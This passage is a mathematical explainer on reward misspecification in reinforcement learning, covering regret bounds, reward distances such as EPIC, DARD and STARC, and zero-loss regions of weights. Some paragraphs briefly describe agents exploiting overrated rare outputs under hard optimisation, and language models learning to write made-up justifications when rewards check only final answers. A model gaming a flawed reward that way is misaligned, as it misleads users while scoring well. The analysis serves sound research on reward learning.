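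The argument breaks down when runs differ in length, because c is subtracted more times in a longer run. We can fix this by treating a finished run as if it continued forever with all features at zero, and choosing a ball that also contains the zero vector. Features between 0 and 1 already meet this condition, so the bound without the factor of 2 still holds for them.

### Errors that change nothing

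In an endless task, the weight of the clock feature could be wrong by any amount without consequence. Potential shaping gives a wider class of harmless errors. Let Φ assign a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the destination. Shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward at every step. Designers use it to reward progress along the way when the real reward arrives only at the end.

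Over a whole run, the added rewards cancel almost completely:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except that of the starting state, which no policy can influence. After T steps a term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over, and it shrinks to zero as T grows if Φ is bounded. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ equal to −c/(1−γ) in every state. If runs can end, the leftover term vanishes only when Φ is zero at the end. A nonzero constant potential fails this condition, so the time taken matters in a task that ends with a delivery.

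If a feature is a shaping term, an error in its weight increases ‖Δw‖ and can change θ, but does not affect how policies compare. More generally, a designer can remove from both weight vectors any component along a direction in which all policies have the same feature expectations, then measure the error in what remains. Karwowski and colleagues do the equivalent for rewards in general before calculating an angle.

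Reward shaping is harmless only if the agent trains with the discount factor used to compute the shaping. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this with a task in which the agent can go straight to its goal or pass through an intermediate state. Suppose the designer uses γ = 0.9 and gives the intermediate state a potential of 100. Shaping then adds 90 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtracts 100 from the reward for the second. At γ = 0.9 these changes cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. If the agent trains with γ = 0.99 instead, shaping lowers the value of the detour by 9, because 90 − 0.99 × 100 = −9. That may be enough to make the agent go straight to the goal.

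When an action has several possible outcomes, changing their rewards is also harmless if the average reward stays the same. For example, if a robot turning a corner is equally likely to end up in either of two rooms, a reward of 1 for the first room and 0 for the second has the same average as the reverse. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution. They cite a proof that the only changes that preserve the ranking of all policies are shaping, redistribution, multiplication by a positive number, and combinations of these. But zero loss requires only the top of the ranking to be right.

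### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Many learned rewards are neural networks with no short list of weights to compare. Researchers have therefore looked for a distance between whole rewards that is small when one can safely be optimised in place of the other. Gleave and colleagues proposed the first, EPIC. To cancel any shaping, it adjusts the reward for each move using the average rewards for leaving the states before and after it, taken over random actions and next states. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

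Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 16K‖R‖₂/(1−γ) times the EPIC distance, where R is the true reward. K reflects how much more often the two optimal policies make any particular move than the sample does. For a uniform sample, K is guaranteed to be at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 4,096 for 4 actions and 32 states. With constants this large, the theorem mainly shows that the loss goes to zero as the distance does.

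EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so its guarantee also holds across tasks with different dynamics. However, it evaluates rewards on moves that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Training data contains no such moves, so the value a learned reward gives them is arbitrary. Calculating EPIC exactly also requires the reward of every move, which is feasible only in small environments, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025).

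Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD, draws next states from a model of the dynamics, so nearly all the moves it considers are realistic. They do not prove a bound on the loss. Skalse and colleagues note that a few impossible moves still enter the calculation. They construct a loop of three states in which two rewards agree on every possible move but have a positive DARD distance.

Their own proposal is a family of distances called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. It has three steps:

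1. Standardise. Replace each reward by a fixed representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. One way is to choose some policy, such as acting at random, calculate its value V(s) from each state, and replace the reward by the average of r + γV(next state) − V(state). Any shaping in r changes V by the opposite amount and drops out.
2. Normalise. Divide the result by its size in some norm, which removes the scale.
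3. Compare. Measure the distance between the two results.

Skalse and Abate use the shortest representative, the ℓ2 norm, and half the ℓ2 distance. The distance is then sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the standardised rewards. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. (They put the distance between rewards at right angles at about 0.5, but the formula gives 0.71.)

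The robot's situation never changes, so it can be treated here as having one state and four actions. Standardising then means subtracting the average of the four rewards from each. The distance from the true reward is 0.28 for the estimate (1, 1.1) and 0.37 for (1, 0.3).

### The two regret bounds

Write V(π) for the value of a policy under the true reward and V̂(π) for its value under the estimated one. Let the range be the true value of the best policy minus that of the worst, and let d be a STARC distance between the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that there are positive constants U and L, which depend on the task and the choice of distance but not on the rewards, such that:

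- for every pair of policies with V̂(π₂) ≥ V̂(π₁), V(π₁) − V(π₂) ≤ U · range · d
- for some pair of policies with V̂(π₂) ≥ V̂(π₁), V(π₁) − V(π₂) ≥ L · range · d

In both cases an agent switches from π₁ to π₂ because the switch looks good under the estimated reward, and the left-hand side is the agent's loss from switching. Setting π₁ = π* and π₂ = π̂ turns the upper bound into a bound on the loss. Its proof uses the same two facts as the standard bound, the limit on how much each policy's value can shift and the factor of 2. But the theorem proves only that U exists, so a designer can't get a number from it without further work.

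The lower bound applies to some pair of policies, neither of which needs to be optimal for any reward. The proof finds the pair by fitting a small sphere inside the set of all policies' visit frequencies and taking two opposite points on it that have equal value under the estimated reward. A large distance therefore guarantees a serious mistake somewhere in the ranking of policies, but the agent may never make it.

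With the estimate (1, 0.35), the robot chooses medium driving, which scores 6.6 under that estimate to fast driving's 6.5, and it loses nothing. Yet this estimate's STARC distance is 0.35, larger than that of the estimate (1, 1.1), which loses 0.6. The distance is large because the estimate ranks fast driving above slow, and switching from slow to fast would reduce the reward under the true weights by 2.2.

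Skalse and colleagues prove that any distance with both bounds agrees with theirs up to constant factors, so no other distance can be much better for this purpose. EPIC has neither bound. Redistribution can bring EPIC's value close to 0 for two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders or, as Skalse and Abate show, close to 1 for two that rank them identically.

### A test on random tasks

Skalse and colleagues also tested how well such distances track the loss between optimal policies. They generated random tasks with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. For each pair, they calculated the loss from optimising each reward when the other is the true one, expressed both losses as fractions of the range, and averaged them.

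| Distance, with ℓ2 norms throughout | Correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| Plain distance between the rewards | 0.304 |
| Normalised only | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC | 0.856 |

Scale made the greatest difference. Normalising alone doubled the correlation, whereas standardising without normalising lowered it to 0.146. The test's design put plain distance at a disadvantage, because it multiplied most of the original random rewards by a number between 0 and 10 and added shaping to half of them. STARC's lead over the other two is less certain because it depends partly on the choice of norms. With ℓ1 norms, one of them weighted by how likely each move is, DARD reaches a correlation of 0.861 and the best STARC distance reaches 0.873. The rewards were random tables of 4,096 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state, rather than weighted sums of a few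 features.

Estimating the distance adds error in larger tasks. Skalse and colleagues sampled moves of a simulated robot arm to estimate the distance between its reward and several variants, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimate was 0.90 for a version that differed only by shaping, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for the negated reward, whose true distance is 2. Independent noise in the two rewards would have this effect, since it makes any pair look closer to unrelated. The estimates still put the variants in the expected order, so they can help choose between candidate rewards, but they are too inaccurate to use in a bound.

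## Cases where the bound is reached

Better measures of the weight error lowered the bound for the delivery robot, but they can't lower it in every task, because in some tasks the agent loses almost exactly 2‖Δw‖B/(1−γ).

### What equality requires

The loss equals the standard bound only if none of the three steps in the proof adds any slack, which requires the following:

- Both policies score the same under the estimated weights. The proof dropped the amount by which π̂ outscores π* there, so that amount must be zero.
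- The weight error Δw points exactly in the direction of μ̂ − μ*. Otherwise the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality overstates their dot product.
- The two policies are 2B/(1−γ) apart. Each must collect the same feature vector, of full length B, at every step, and the two vectors must be opposite.

If policies tie exactly under the wrong weights, the agent might choose the best one and lose nothing. To guarantee a loss, an example must make a worse policy score slightly higher under those weights.

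### The fork

A robot starts at a fork. The left branch yields features (0, 1) at every step forever, and the right branch yields (0, −1). The discount factor is 0.9, the true weights are (1, 0.1), and the estimated weights are (1, −0.001).

Under the true weights, the left branch earns 0.1 per step and is worth 1, while the right branch is worth −1. Under the estimated weights, the left branch is worth −0.01 and the right branch 0.01, so the robot turns right and loses 2 in true value. The weight error has length 0.101 and B is 1, so the standard bound is 2 × 0.101 × 1 × 10 = 2.02.

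The bound approaches the loss as the estimate moves closer to the tie. With a second weight of −0.0001, the loss is still 2 and the bound is 2.002. Replacing the constant 2 in the bound with 1.99 would give 1.992, which is less than the loss. The same construction works for any γ and any B, so no constant smaller than 2 is valid for all problems.

The refinements from the previous section don't help here either. The branches are 20 apart, so the diameter bound is also 2.02. Rescaling the estimate doesn't bring it closer to the true weights, and the features are already centred on zero. Yet the estimate looks good, because its direction is only 5.8° from that of the true weights.

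The fork also shows that two full value shifts in opposite directions can occur together, which the two-state task of Lobel and Parr does not settle. The estimate undervalues the left branch by 1.01 and overvalues the right branch by 1.01. If such shifts could never occur together, doubling the value shift to bound the loss would make the bound looser than necessary.

Getting the sign of every weight right does not rule out such cases. Let the branches yield (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), with true weights (0.86, 0.52) and estimated weights (0.8, 0.6). Under the estimated weights, both branches are worth zero, while their true values are 1 and −1. The weight error has length 0.1, so the bound is 2, and a robot that breaks the tie the wrong way loses exactly that much.

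### Relaxing the conditions

The table changes one thing at a time in the original fork.

| Change | Loss | Standard bound | Loss as a share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.02 | 99% |
| The second estimated weight is −0.1 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| There are 99 more features, always zero, and each of their weights is also off by 0.101 | 2 | 20.2 | 10% |
| The right branch yields (0, 0) | 1 | 2.02 | 50% |
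| The branches rejoin after one step | 0.2 | 2.02 | 10% |

When the estimate ranks the wrong branch well above the right one, the bound grows but the loss stays the same, because the robot was already making the worst choice. If the second estimated weight is +0.001 instead, the robot turns left and loses nothing, although the bound is still 1.98. The loss jumps from 0 to 2 when that weight changes by 0.002.

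The 99 extra weights lengthen Δw without affecting either branch, so Δw no longer points along the difference between the policies. When the right branch yields nothing, the policies are only half as far apart. Centring the features would halve the bound in that case.

Giving the robot more options can also bring the policies closer together. Suppose it can choose a branch in any direction, so that every feature vector of length 1 is available. The best branch under the true weights has features in the direction of w*, and the robot picks the branch in the direction of ŵ, only 5.8° away. With the same weights, B and γ, it loses about 0.05, one-fortieth of the bound. A small error in the weights can cause a large loss only when there are two very different options and no better option between them.

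### When the horizon factor is real

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ) multiplies the bound by 100, whether the two policies differ forever or for a single step. If they collect opposite features for the first k steps and the same features afterwards, the correct factor is (1−γ^k)/(1−γ).

For the fork's weights and γ = 0.99, the standard bound is 20.2.

| Steps for which the branches differ | Correct factor | Loss | Loss as a share of the bound |
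|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 9% |
| 69 | 50 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 63 | 12.7 | 63% |
| For ever | 100 | 20 | 99% |

The loss is also smaller when the fork comes late. If the robot reaches it after 100 steps, discounting reduces even a permanent loss to 37% of what it would be if the fork were at the start.

The full factor can arise from one lasting choice, as at the fork, or from the same mistake repeated at every step. For example, a robot might set a switch at each step, receiving (0, 1) in one position and (0, −1) in the other. Each wrong setting costs 0.2, and a robot that always sets the switch wrongly loses 20 in total. The standard bound is the same in both cases. However, a designer who notices the problem after ten steps can correct the weights and limit the second robot's loss to 1.9, while the same correction would come too late for a robot that has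 already taken the wrong branch at the fork.

Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert, call this difference recoverability. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) defines a task as u-recoverable if a single wrong action can reduce the total reward by at most u when the expert takes over afterward. If the wrong action causes a car crash that no driver could recover from, u can be as large as the number of steps in the run. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes such tasks as cliff-like.

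The same quantity limits the loss from wrong weights. Let N be the expected discounted number of steps at which the agent takes an action that is not optimal under the true weights. If no such action costs more than u, then

loss ≤ uN

At the fork with γ = 0.99, one wrong turn loses 20, so u = 20 and N = 1. With the switch, u = 0.2 and N = 100. The horizon factor actually applies if either u or N is large, but a designer can sometimes show that both are small.

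*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares three small tasks in which an agent that leaves the right state can return after one step, after k steps or never. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step it spends elsewhere. Suppose it makes mistakes at a rate of ε over T steps. If it can recover in k steps, a method that asks the expert for corrections in the states the agent actually reaches keeps the total error to the order of kTε. If it can never recover, the error can grow as T²ε under every method the paper considers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also links the slower growth to a small u.

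Those results concern occasional mistakes, but an agent with wrong weights repeats its mistake whenever the same situation recurs. N can therefore be large even when each mistake is easy to undo.

An irreversible choice doesn't bring in the full factor either, unless its consequences continue. In the grid task of *Robust Successor Features*, one exit gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1. If the penalty for each step is large enough, the agent heads for the nearest exit, even if it's the one that gives −1. The agent can't undo this choice, but both exits end the run, so the difference of 2 counts only once.

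### Tasks that resemble the fork

Some medical decisions come close to the bound. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports on ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men whose prostate cancer had not spread to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After a median of 15 years, the cancer had killed 3.1%, 2.2% and 2.9% of the three groups, respectively, according to the review *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

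The side effects differ much more. Lane, Donovan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments*, found that 85% of men had erectile dysfunction six years after surgery, compared with 53% of those who stayed on monitoring. After surgery, 20% still needed incontinence pads every day. So the best treatment for each man depends heavily on how much he minds these effects.

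Doctors may not know how much weight their patients give to different aspects of treatment. Tentori, Pighin and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the gap*, asked urologists to estimate these weights for eight aspects of treatment and for patients they had already advised. Their estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.33 with the patients' answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Architects who had never met the patients, and knew little more than their ages, scored 0.29. Neither group did well, but the study had only 20 patients, so it can't show that the two groups were equally good.

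The choice only partly matches the fork. The harm from surgery can last for years, which makes much of the horizon factor real. But the rates of erectile dysfunction differ by 32 percentage points out of a possible 100, so the options are far from opposite. The choice is also irreversible in only one direction, because a man can often switch from monitoring to treatment but can't undo surgery. Of the 1,135 men whom Lane and colleagues followed from the start of monitoring, 318 switched to surgery or radiotherapy within six years. Waiting has its own risk, since the cancer spread in 9.4% of the trial's monitoring group, compared with 4.7% of its surgery group.

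Wrong weights seem to have affected many patients with a different condition, benign enlargement of the prostate. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* describes how surgery rates for it in the early 1980s varied widely between American regions, along with the views of local urologists. On average, patients preferred less surgery than surgeons were performing.

The decision to put a self-driving car on the road can be another near-tie. Knox and colleagues calculate how many kilometres the car must drive per collision for driving and staying off the road to score equally under a published reward. If the car's actual record is near that figure, a small change in the collision weight determines whether it drives at all, and the two options differ greatly in how many collisions they cause. The operator can withdraw the car later to prevent further collisions, but can't undo those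 that have already happened.

### Whether such cases are contrived

The fork may combine several unlikely conditions. If a reward has 100 weights and the error points in a random direction, the cosine of its angle with the difference between two given policies is typically about 0.1, which alone removes about nine-tenths of the bound. The two policies must also be nearly tied under the estimated weights. Near-ties may be uncommon, and Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) prove in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that when they are, the average loss shrinks faster than the bound as estimates improve.

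The agent picks π̂ by its estimated score, which includes the error. Among many policies of similar true value, it tends to pick one whose score the error raises relative to the others, so the error and μ̂ − μ* are more closely aligned than they would be by chance. The calculation with the random direction doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the two policies are fixed before the error occurs.

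*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a simple example of this selection effect. A proposed change to an AI system would make it worse by e, and a test measures the effect with an error that has mean zero and standard deviation e. The developer accepts the change only if the measured effect is positive, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, the error averages 1.53e in the change's favour, even though it averages zero across all tests.

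In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model can give two common answers, with acceptability 0.9 and 0.6, or a rare one with acceptability 0.4, which it produces 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that should have no weight. It ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks sound in everyday use. But the rare answer has so much of the spurious feature that it scores highest. An agent that fully optimises the reward gives the rare answer and loses 0.5 in acceptability compared with the best answer. If both features lie between 0 and 1, the single-step bound is 0.8, with the weight error measured in ℓ1. The loss is more than 60% of the bound, even though the example doesn't rely on an arranged near-tie.

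The harm may appear only when the agent optimises hard. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the average true reward when an agent draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The score overrates some rare, poor outputs. As n grows, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. The largest overestimate for any output is 0.9, and the average overestimate for the outputs the agent keeps approaches this maximum as n grows.

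*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient training, which gradually makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Errors on outputs that score below the model's initial average usually do little harm, because training moves away from those outputs anyway. Giving a mediocre output too low a score can even help, because training is then less likely to stall on it. The harmful errors are overestimates that draw the model towards poor outputs.

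Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently rare outputs hardly affect training. This is compatible with the example of the rare answer because their result depends on how long the agent trains. The probability below which an output can safely be ignored shrinks exponentially with training time. The standard bound assumes that the agent fully optimises the estimated reward, and in that limit even a very rare output can determine the loss.

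## Why many weight errors cost nothing

At the fork, a tiny change in the estimated weights can turn a loss of zero into the largest possible loss, but only if it crosses the tie between the two branches. On either side of the tie, the designer can change the weights a great deal without changing what the robot does. Most tasks have several such ties, which divide the space of weights into regions, each with a different best policy. If the estimated and true weights lie in the same region, the loss is exactly zero, even if the standard bound is large.

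### The polytope of feature expectations

The delivery robot's four styles are the points (10, −10), (8, −4), (5, −1) and (0, 0) in a plane with speed on one axis and damage on the other. The robot can also choose a style at random at the start, so its achievable feature expectations fill the whole quadrilateral with these corners.

Every task with finitely many states and actions has such a figure, called a polytope, though usually in more dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Karwowski and colleagues prove this for visit counts, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. They start with a policy that acts at random in some states, and pick a deterministic policy that uses only actions the random one might take. They then subtract as large a share of the deterministic policy's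 visit counts as they can without making any count negative. The remaining counts, once rescaled, are those of another policy with fewer random choices. Repeating this until no randomness is left shows that the original policy's visit counts are a weighted average of those of deterministic policies. Multiplying each visit count by the features of that state and action and adding up the results gives the feature expectations, which therefore also form a polytope.

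The second polytope often has far fewer corners than there are deterministic policies. With 32 states and 4 actions, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ deterministic policies, but if there is only one feature, the polytope is a line segment and only the policies at its two ends matter. In *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, Yang (2026) describes a task in which each added state doubles the number of different totals of a single feature. Even there, a positive weight always selects the highest total and a negative weight the lowest.

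A weighted sum is always largest at a corner. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states this for rewards that depend on the state, and adds that every corner is optimal for some reward. A point that isn't a corner can tie for best but can't be the only best choice. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a mine owner who prefers a site with two minerals over sites with only one, perhaps to please more clients. If the mixed site yields too little of each mineral, no prices make it the best choice. A linear reward then can't express the owner's preference, and the results here don't apply.

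### The shape of the best value

Let V*(w) be the value of the best policy under the weights w. Since some corner is always optimal,

V*(w) = the largest of w·μ₁, w·μ₂, …, w·μₙ

where μ₁ to μₙ are the corners. If only one weight varies, each corner's value is a straight line and V* follows whichever line is highest. It is therefore made of straight pieces, and it is convex, which means that its slope never decreases. For the robot with speed weight 1 and damage weight d, V* is

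- 10 − 10d for d up to 1/3, where fast driving is best
- 8 − 4d for d from 1/3 to 1, where medium driving is best
- 5 − d for d from 1 to 5, where slow driving is best
- 0 for larger d, where the robot should stand idle.

The slope on each piece is the damage feature of the best style. With several weights, the slopes of V* are the feature expectations of the best policy.

On a graph of V*, the value of the agent's policy π̂ under weights w is a straight line, w·μ̂. This line touches V* at ŵ, where π̂ is optimal, and never rises above it. The loss is the gap between the line and V* at the true weights w*. If the estimated damage weight is 0.3, the line is 10 − 10d, where d is the damage weight. At the true damage weight of 0.8, the line is at 2 and V* is 4.8, so the loss is 2.8.

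The line and V* separate only where V* has a kink. From there the gap grows in proportion to the change of slope, so

loss = the sum, over the kinks between ŵ and w*, of (change of slope) × (distance from the kink to w*)

An estimate of 0.3 has one kink between it and the true weight of 0.8. The kink is at 1/3, which is 0.467 from the true weight, and the slope changes by 6 there, so the loss is 6 × 0.467 = 2.8. An estimate of 6 has two kinks between it and the true weight, at 5 and at 1, where the slope changes by 1 and 3, so the loss is 1 × 4.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 4.8. When several weights are wrong, the formula applies along the straight line from ŵ to w*, and the loss is zero if there is no kink on that line.

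### Zero-loss regions

A corner μᵢ is optimal for all weights that satisfy

w·(μᵢ − μⱼ) ≥ 0 for every other corner μⱼ

Each condition keeps the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. Together, the conditions define a cone, so multiplying any weights in the cone by a positive number gives weights that are also in the cone.

Medium driving is optimal for weights that point between 18.4° and 45° from the speed axis. The true weights are at 38.7°, so an estimate could be off by up to 20.2° towards speed or 6.3° towards damage without losing any reward. The robot's two estimates are off by 22° and 9.1°, which puts both just outside this range.

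The table shows the loss for a range of estimated damage weights when the true one is 0.8.

| Estimated damage weight | Style chosen | Loss | Standard bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 2.8 | 22.6 |
| 0.3 | Fast | 2.8 | 14.1 |
| 0.4 | Medium | 0 | 11.3 |
| 0.6 | Medium | 0 | 5.66 |
| 0.95 | Medium | 0 | 4.24 |
| 1.1 | Slow | 0.6 | 8.49 |
| 3 | Slow | 0.6 | 62.2 |
| 6 | Idle | 4.8 | 147 |

The loss is a step function of the estimated weight, while the standard bound grows steadily as the estimate moves away from the true weight in either direction. Halving the damage weight to 0.4 causes no loss, and nearly quadrupling it to 3 causes no more loss than setting it to 1.1.

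*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) states the rule for tasks with many states: the loss is zero if the true policy is optimal under the estimated weights. The paper excludes only rewards that are the same in every state, but the rule can also fail at the edges of the region, where policies tie. At a damage weight of exactly 1/3, fast and medium driving score the same, and a robot that chooses fast driving loses 2.8. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by requiring every optimal action to score strictly higher than every action that isn't optimal.

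This strict condition can serve as a test for robots. In one of Brown, Schneider and colleagues' examples, a robot on an island gets 50 for reaching its goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for entering the water. A tester can show that a robot's weights will cause no loss from any starting square by asking just two questions: whether it would rather go to the goal than visit more ordinary squares, and whether it prefers ordinary squares to water. The tester doesn't need to know the robot's weights, but the test assumes that the robot uses the same features and optimises its own weights perfectly.

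Since a cone is convex, a designer can sometimes cover a range of weights with two training runs. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) proves that if the same feature expectations are optimal for two weight vectors, they are optimal for every mixture of the two. If the robot drives at the same medium speed with damage weights of 0.4 and 0.9, the designer needs no further runs for the weights in between.

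*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures uncertainty about a reward by the volume of weights that fit the human feedback, but this volume is a poor guide to loss. Knowing only that the damage weight is between 0.4 and 0.9 guarantees zero loss, even though the interval is wide. The interval from 0.99 to 1.01 is much narrower but includes a tie, so it does not give the same guarantee. Brown and Niekum made a similar objection to an earlier teaching method, which stopped asking for demonstrations once the volume was small enough. They added that demonstrating two equally good actions in the same state reduces the volume to zero, even though infinitely many rewards may still fit.

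### The width and margin bounds

The polytope gives a tighter bound when the designer knows which weights are likely to be wrong. The proof of the standard bound showed that the loss is at most Δw·(μ̂ − μ*). Both μ̂ and μ* lie in the polytope, so

loss ≤ (largest Δw·μ in the polytope) − (smallest Δw·μ in the polytope)

The right-hand side is the width of the polytope in the direction of Δw, multiplied by ‖Δw‖. It equals V*(Δw) + V*(−Δw), so a designer can compute it by solving two planning problems, one with reward weights Δw and one with −Δw.

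If only the damage weight is wrong, the relevant width is the range of the damage totals, which is 10. The bound is then 3 for the estimate (1, 1.1) and 5 for (1, 0.3). As with the angle bound, the designer may first multiply the estimate by any positive number, and the best choice lowers these bounds to 2.61 and 2.86. The second is close to the actual loss of 2.8, while the angle bound for that estimate was 6.77. The improvement is so large because the robot's polytope is long and thin, 14.1 across at its longest and 2.83 at its thinnest, and multiplying (1, 0.3) by 2/7 makes the error point in the thin direction.

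A designer who knows only the length of the error has to assume the worst direction, which is the one in which the polytope is widest. The polytope's greatest width is its diameter D, so the width bound becomes the diameter bound, ‖Δw‖D.

The width bound never reaches zero unless the error has no effect on how policies compare. To prove that a real error costs nothing, we need the margin: the gap, under the true weights, between the best corner and the best corner that isn't optimal. Call it m. If the agent chose a corner that isn't optimal, it would lose at least m. But it can't lose more than ‖Δw‖D. Therefore

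loss = 0 whenever ‖Δw‖D < m

The same holds if several corners tie under ŵ and the agent mixes them, because each one must be optimal under w*.

The robot's margin is 4.8 − 4.2 = 0.6, so any error shorter than 0.6/14.1 = 0.042 causes no loss. This bound is cautious because D = 14.1 is the distance between fast driving and idling, and neither is the second-best style. A corner at distance dⱼ from the best one, with a value gⱼ lower, can overtake it only if the error has length at least gⱼ/dⱼ. This ratio is 0.141 for slow driving, 0.443 for fast driving and 0.537 for idling. Any error shorter than 0.141 therefore causes no loss. No larger bound would hold for errors in every direction, because 0.141 is the distance from the true weights to the nearest edge of the cone.

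The argument also works with ŵ and w* exchanged, which is useful because in practice the designer knows only ŵ. If a single corner is best under ŵ by a margin larger than ‖Δw‖D, it is also the only best corner under w*. For example, if the estimate is (1, 0.5), medium driving scores 6 and fast driving scores 5. The margin is 1, so the designer can rule out a loss if ‖Δw‖ is below 0.071. Using the separate ratios raises this limit to 0.158.

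The separate ratios matter even more in tasks with many states. Changing one action in a state that the agent rarely visits gives a corner almost as good as the best, so m may be tiny, but the new corner is also very close to the best one. If the agent reaches the state in one run out of a thousand, both gⱼ and dⱼ are a thousandth of what they would be if every run reached it, and their ratio is unchanged. Having many states is still a problem because each one may add a tie, and a single close tie is enough to make the cone narrow.

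### Sudden changes in behaviour

Raising the estimated damage weight from 0.999 to 1.001 makes the robot switch from medium to slow driving. Its speed falls by more than a third and its damage by three quarters. But V* falls only from 4.004 to 3.999.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that this contrast holds in general. A small change in the reward shifts the best obtainable values only slightly, but it can abruptly change which actions are best wherever two actions tie.

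The change of behaviour causes a large loss only if the true weights are far from the tie. If the true damage weight is 0.999 and the estimate is 1.001, the robot drives slowly when it should drive at medium speed, but it loses only 3 × 0.001 = 0.003. If the true weight is 0.8, the same switch loses 0.6. The loss therefore varies continuously with the true weights when the estimate is fixed, but it jumps as the estimate crosses a tie when the true weights are fixed.

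Xu is mainly concerned with language models, whose behaviour is what people use. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a sound argument and a made-up justification can score the same, and a small bonus for brevity or formatting may determine which one the model learns to write. The score hardly changes, but the reader gets something quite different. If readers care about the difference, the true reward has to include it, and then the loss may be large. Xu also proves that rewarding the model for keeping some randomness in its behaviour removes the jumps in behaviour, though the resulting policy falls somewhat short of optimal.

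### Finding a policy for every weight

Because the polytope has finitely many corners, some finite set of policies contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. The survey on multi-objective decisions calls this a convex coverage set. A designer who stores such a set and later learns the true weights can pick the policy in it with the highest w·μ and lose nothing.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, show how a learning agent can find such a set without trying every weight. They build on optimistic linear support, an existing planning algorithm. For the robot, with a damage weight anywhere between 0 and 1.5, it works as follows:

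1. Train at the two ends of the range. At 0 the best style is fast driving, worth 10 − 10d. At 1.5 it is slow driving, worth 5 − d.
2. Find where these two lines cross, which is at d = 0.556. Both styles are worth 4.44 there.
3. Train at the crossing. This finds medium driving, worth 5.78.
4. Find the new crossings. Medium driving crosses fast driving at 1/3 and slow driving at 1.
5. Train at both. Neither run finds anything better, so the set is complete.

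If the best stored policy matches V* at every crossing and at both ends of the range, it matches V* everywhere in the range. Between two neighbouring crossings, the best value among the stored policies is a straight line. V* is convex, so the gap between V* and that line is also convex, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends.

The robot needed five training runs and three policies to achieve zero loss over the whole range of weights. Using the standard bound to choose evenly spaced weights took 36 runs and guaranteed only a loss of at most 0.6.

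The algorithm is "optimistic" because it first visits the crossing with the greatest possible improvement. Convexity means that V* can't rise above a straight line drawn between two of its known points. After the first two runs, this limits V* at the crossing to 7.59, so training there could gain at most 3.15. After the third run, the possible gains at the two remaining crossings are 0.80 and 0.71. A designer who can accept a loss of 0.8 could stop at that point, although the set is already complete. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses the same argument for language models with several objectives, to check whether existing policies cover a new set of weights before training another policy.

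Alegre and colleagues tested their version in a simulated treasure hunt, in which a submarine weighs a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. Once it had learned just three policies, combining them with generalised policy improvement reproduced every policy in the complete set. On a simulated robot arm, their method reached its best performance after learning five policies, and competing methods had not matched that after learning three times as many. Neural networks estimated the arm's feature expectations, so the guarantee of zero loss holds only approximately there.

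### When there are many corners

The number of corners can be very large. Yang describes a task with a series of yes-or-no choices, each of which sets its own feature to 0 or 1. With 20 choices, the polytope is a 20-dimensional cube with 2²⁰ corners, more than a million, and a complete set needs a policy for each one. Yang also shows that the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the task's description, even with only two features.

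The zero-loss regions can be large even when there are many corners. In the cube, the best choice for each feature depends only on the sign of its weight, so an error of any size causes no loss if it leaves all 20 signs unchanged.

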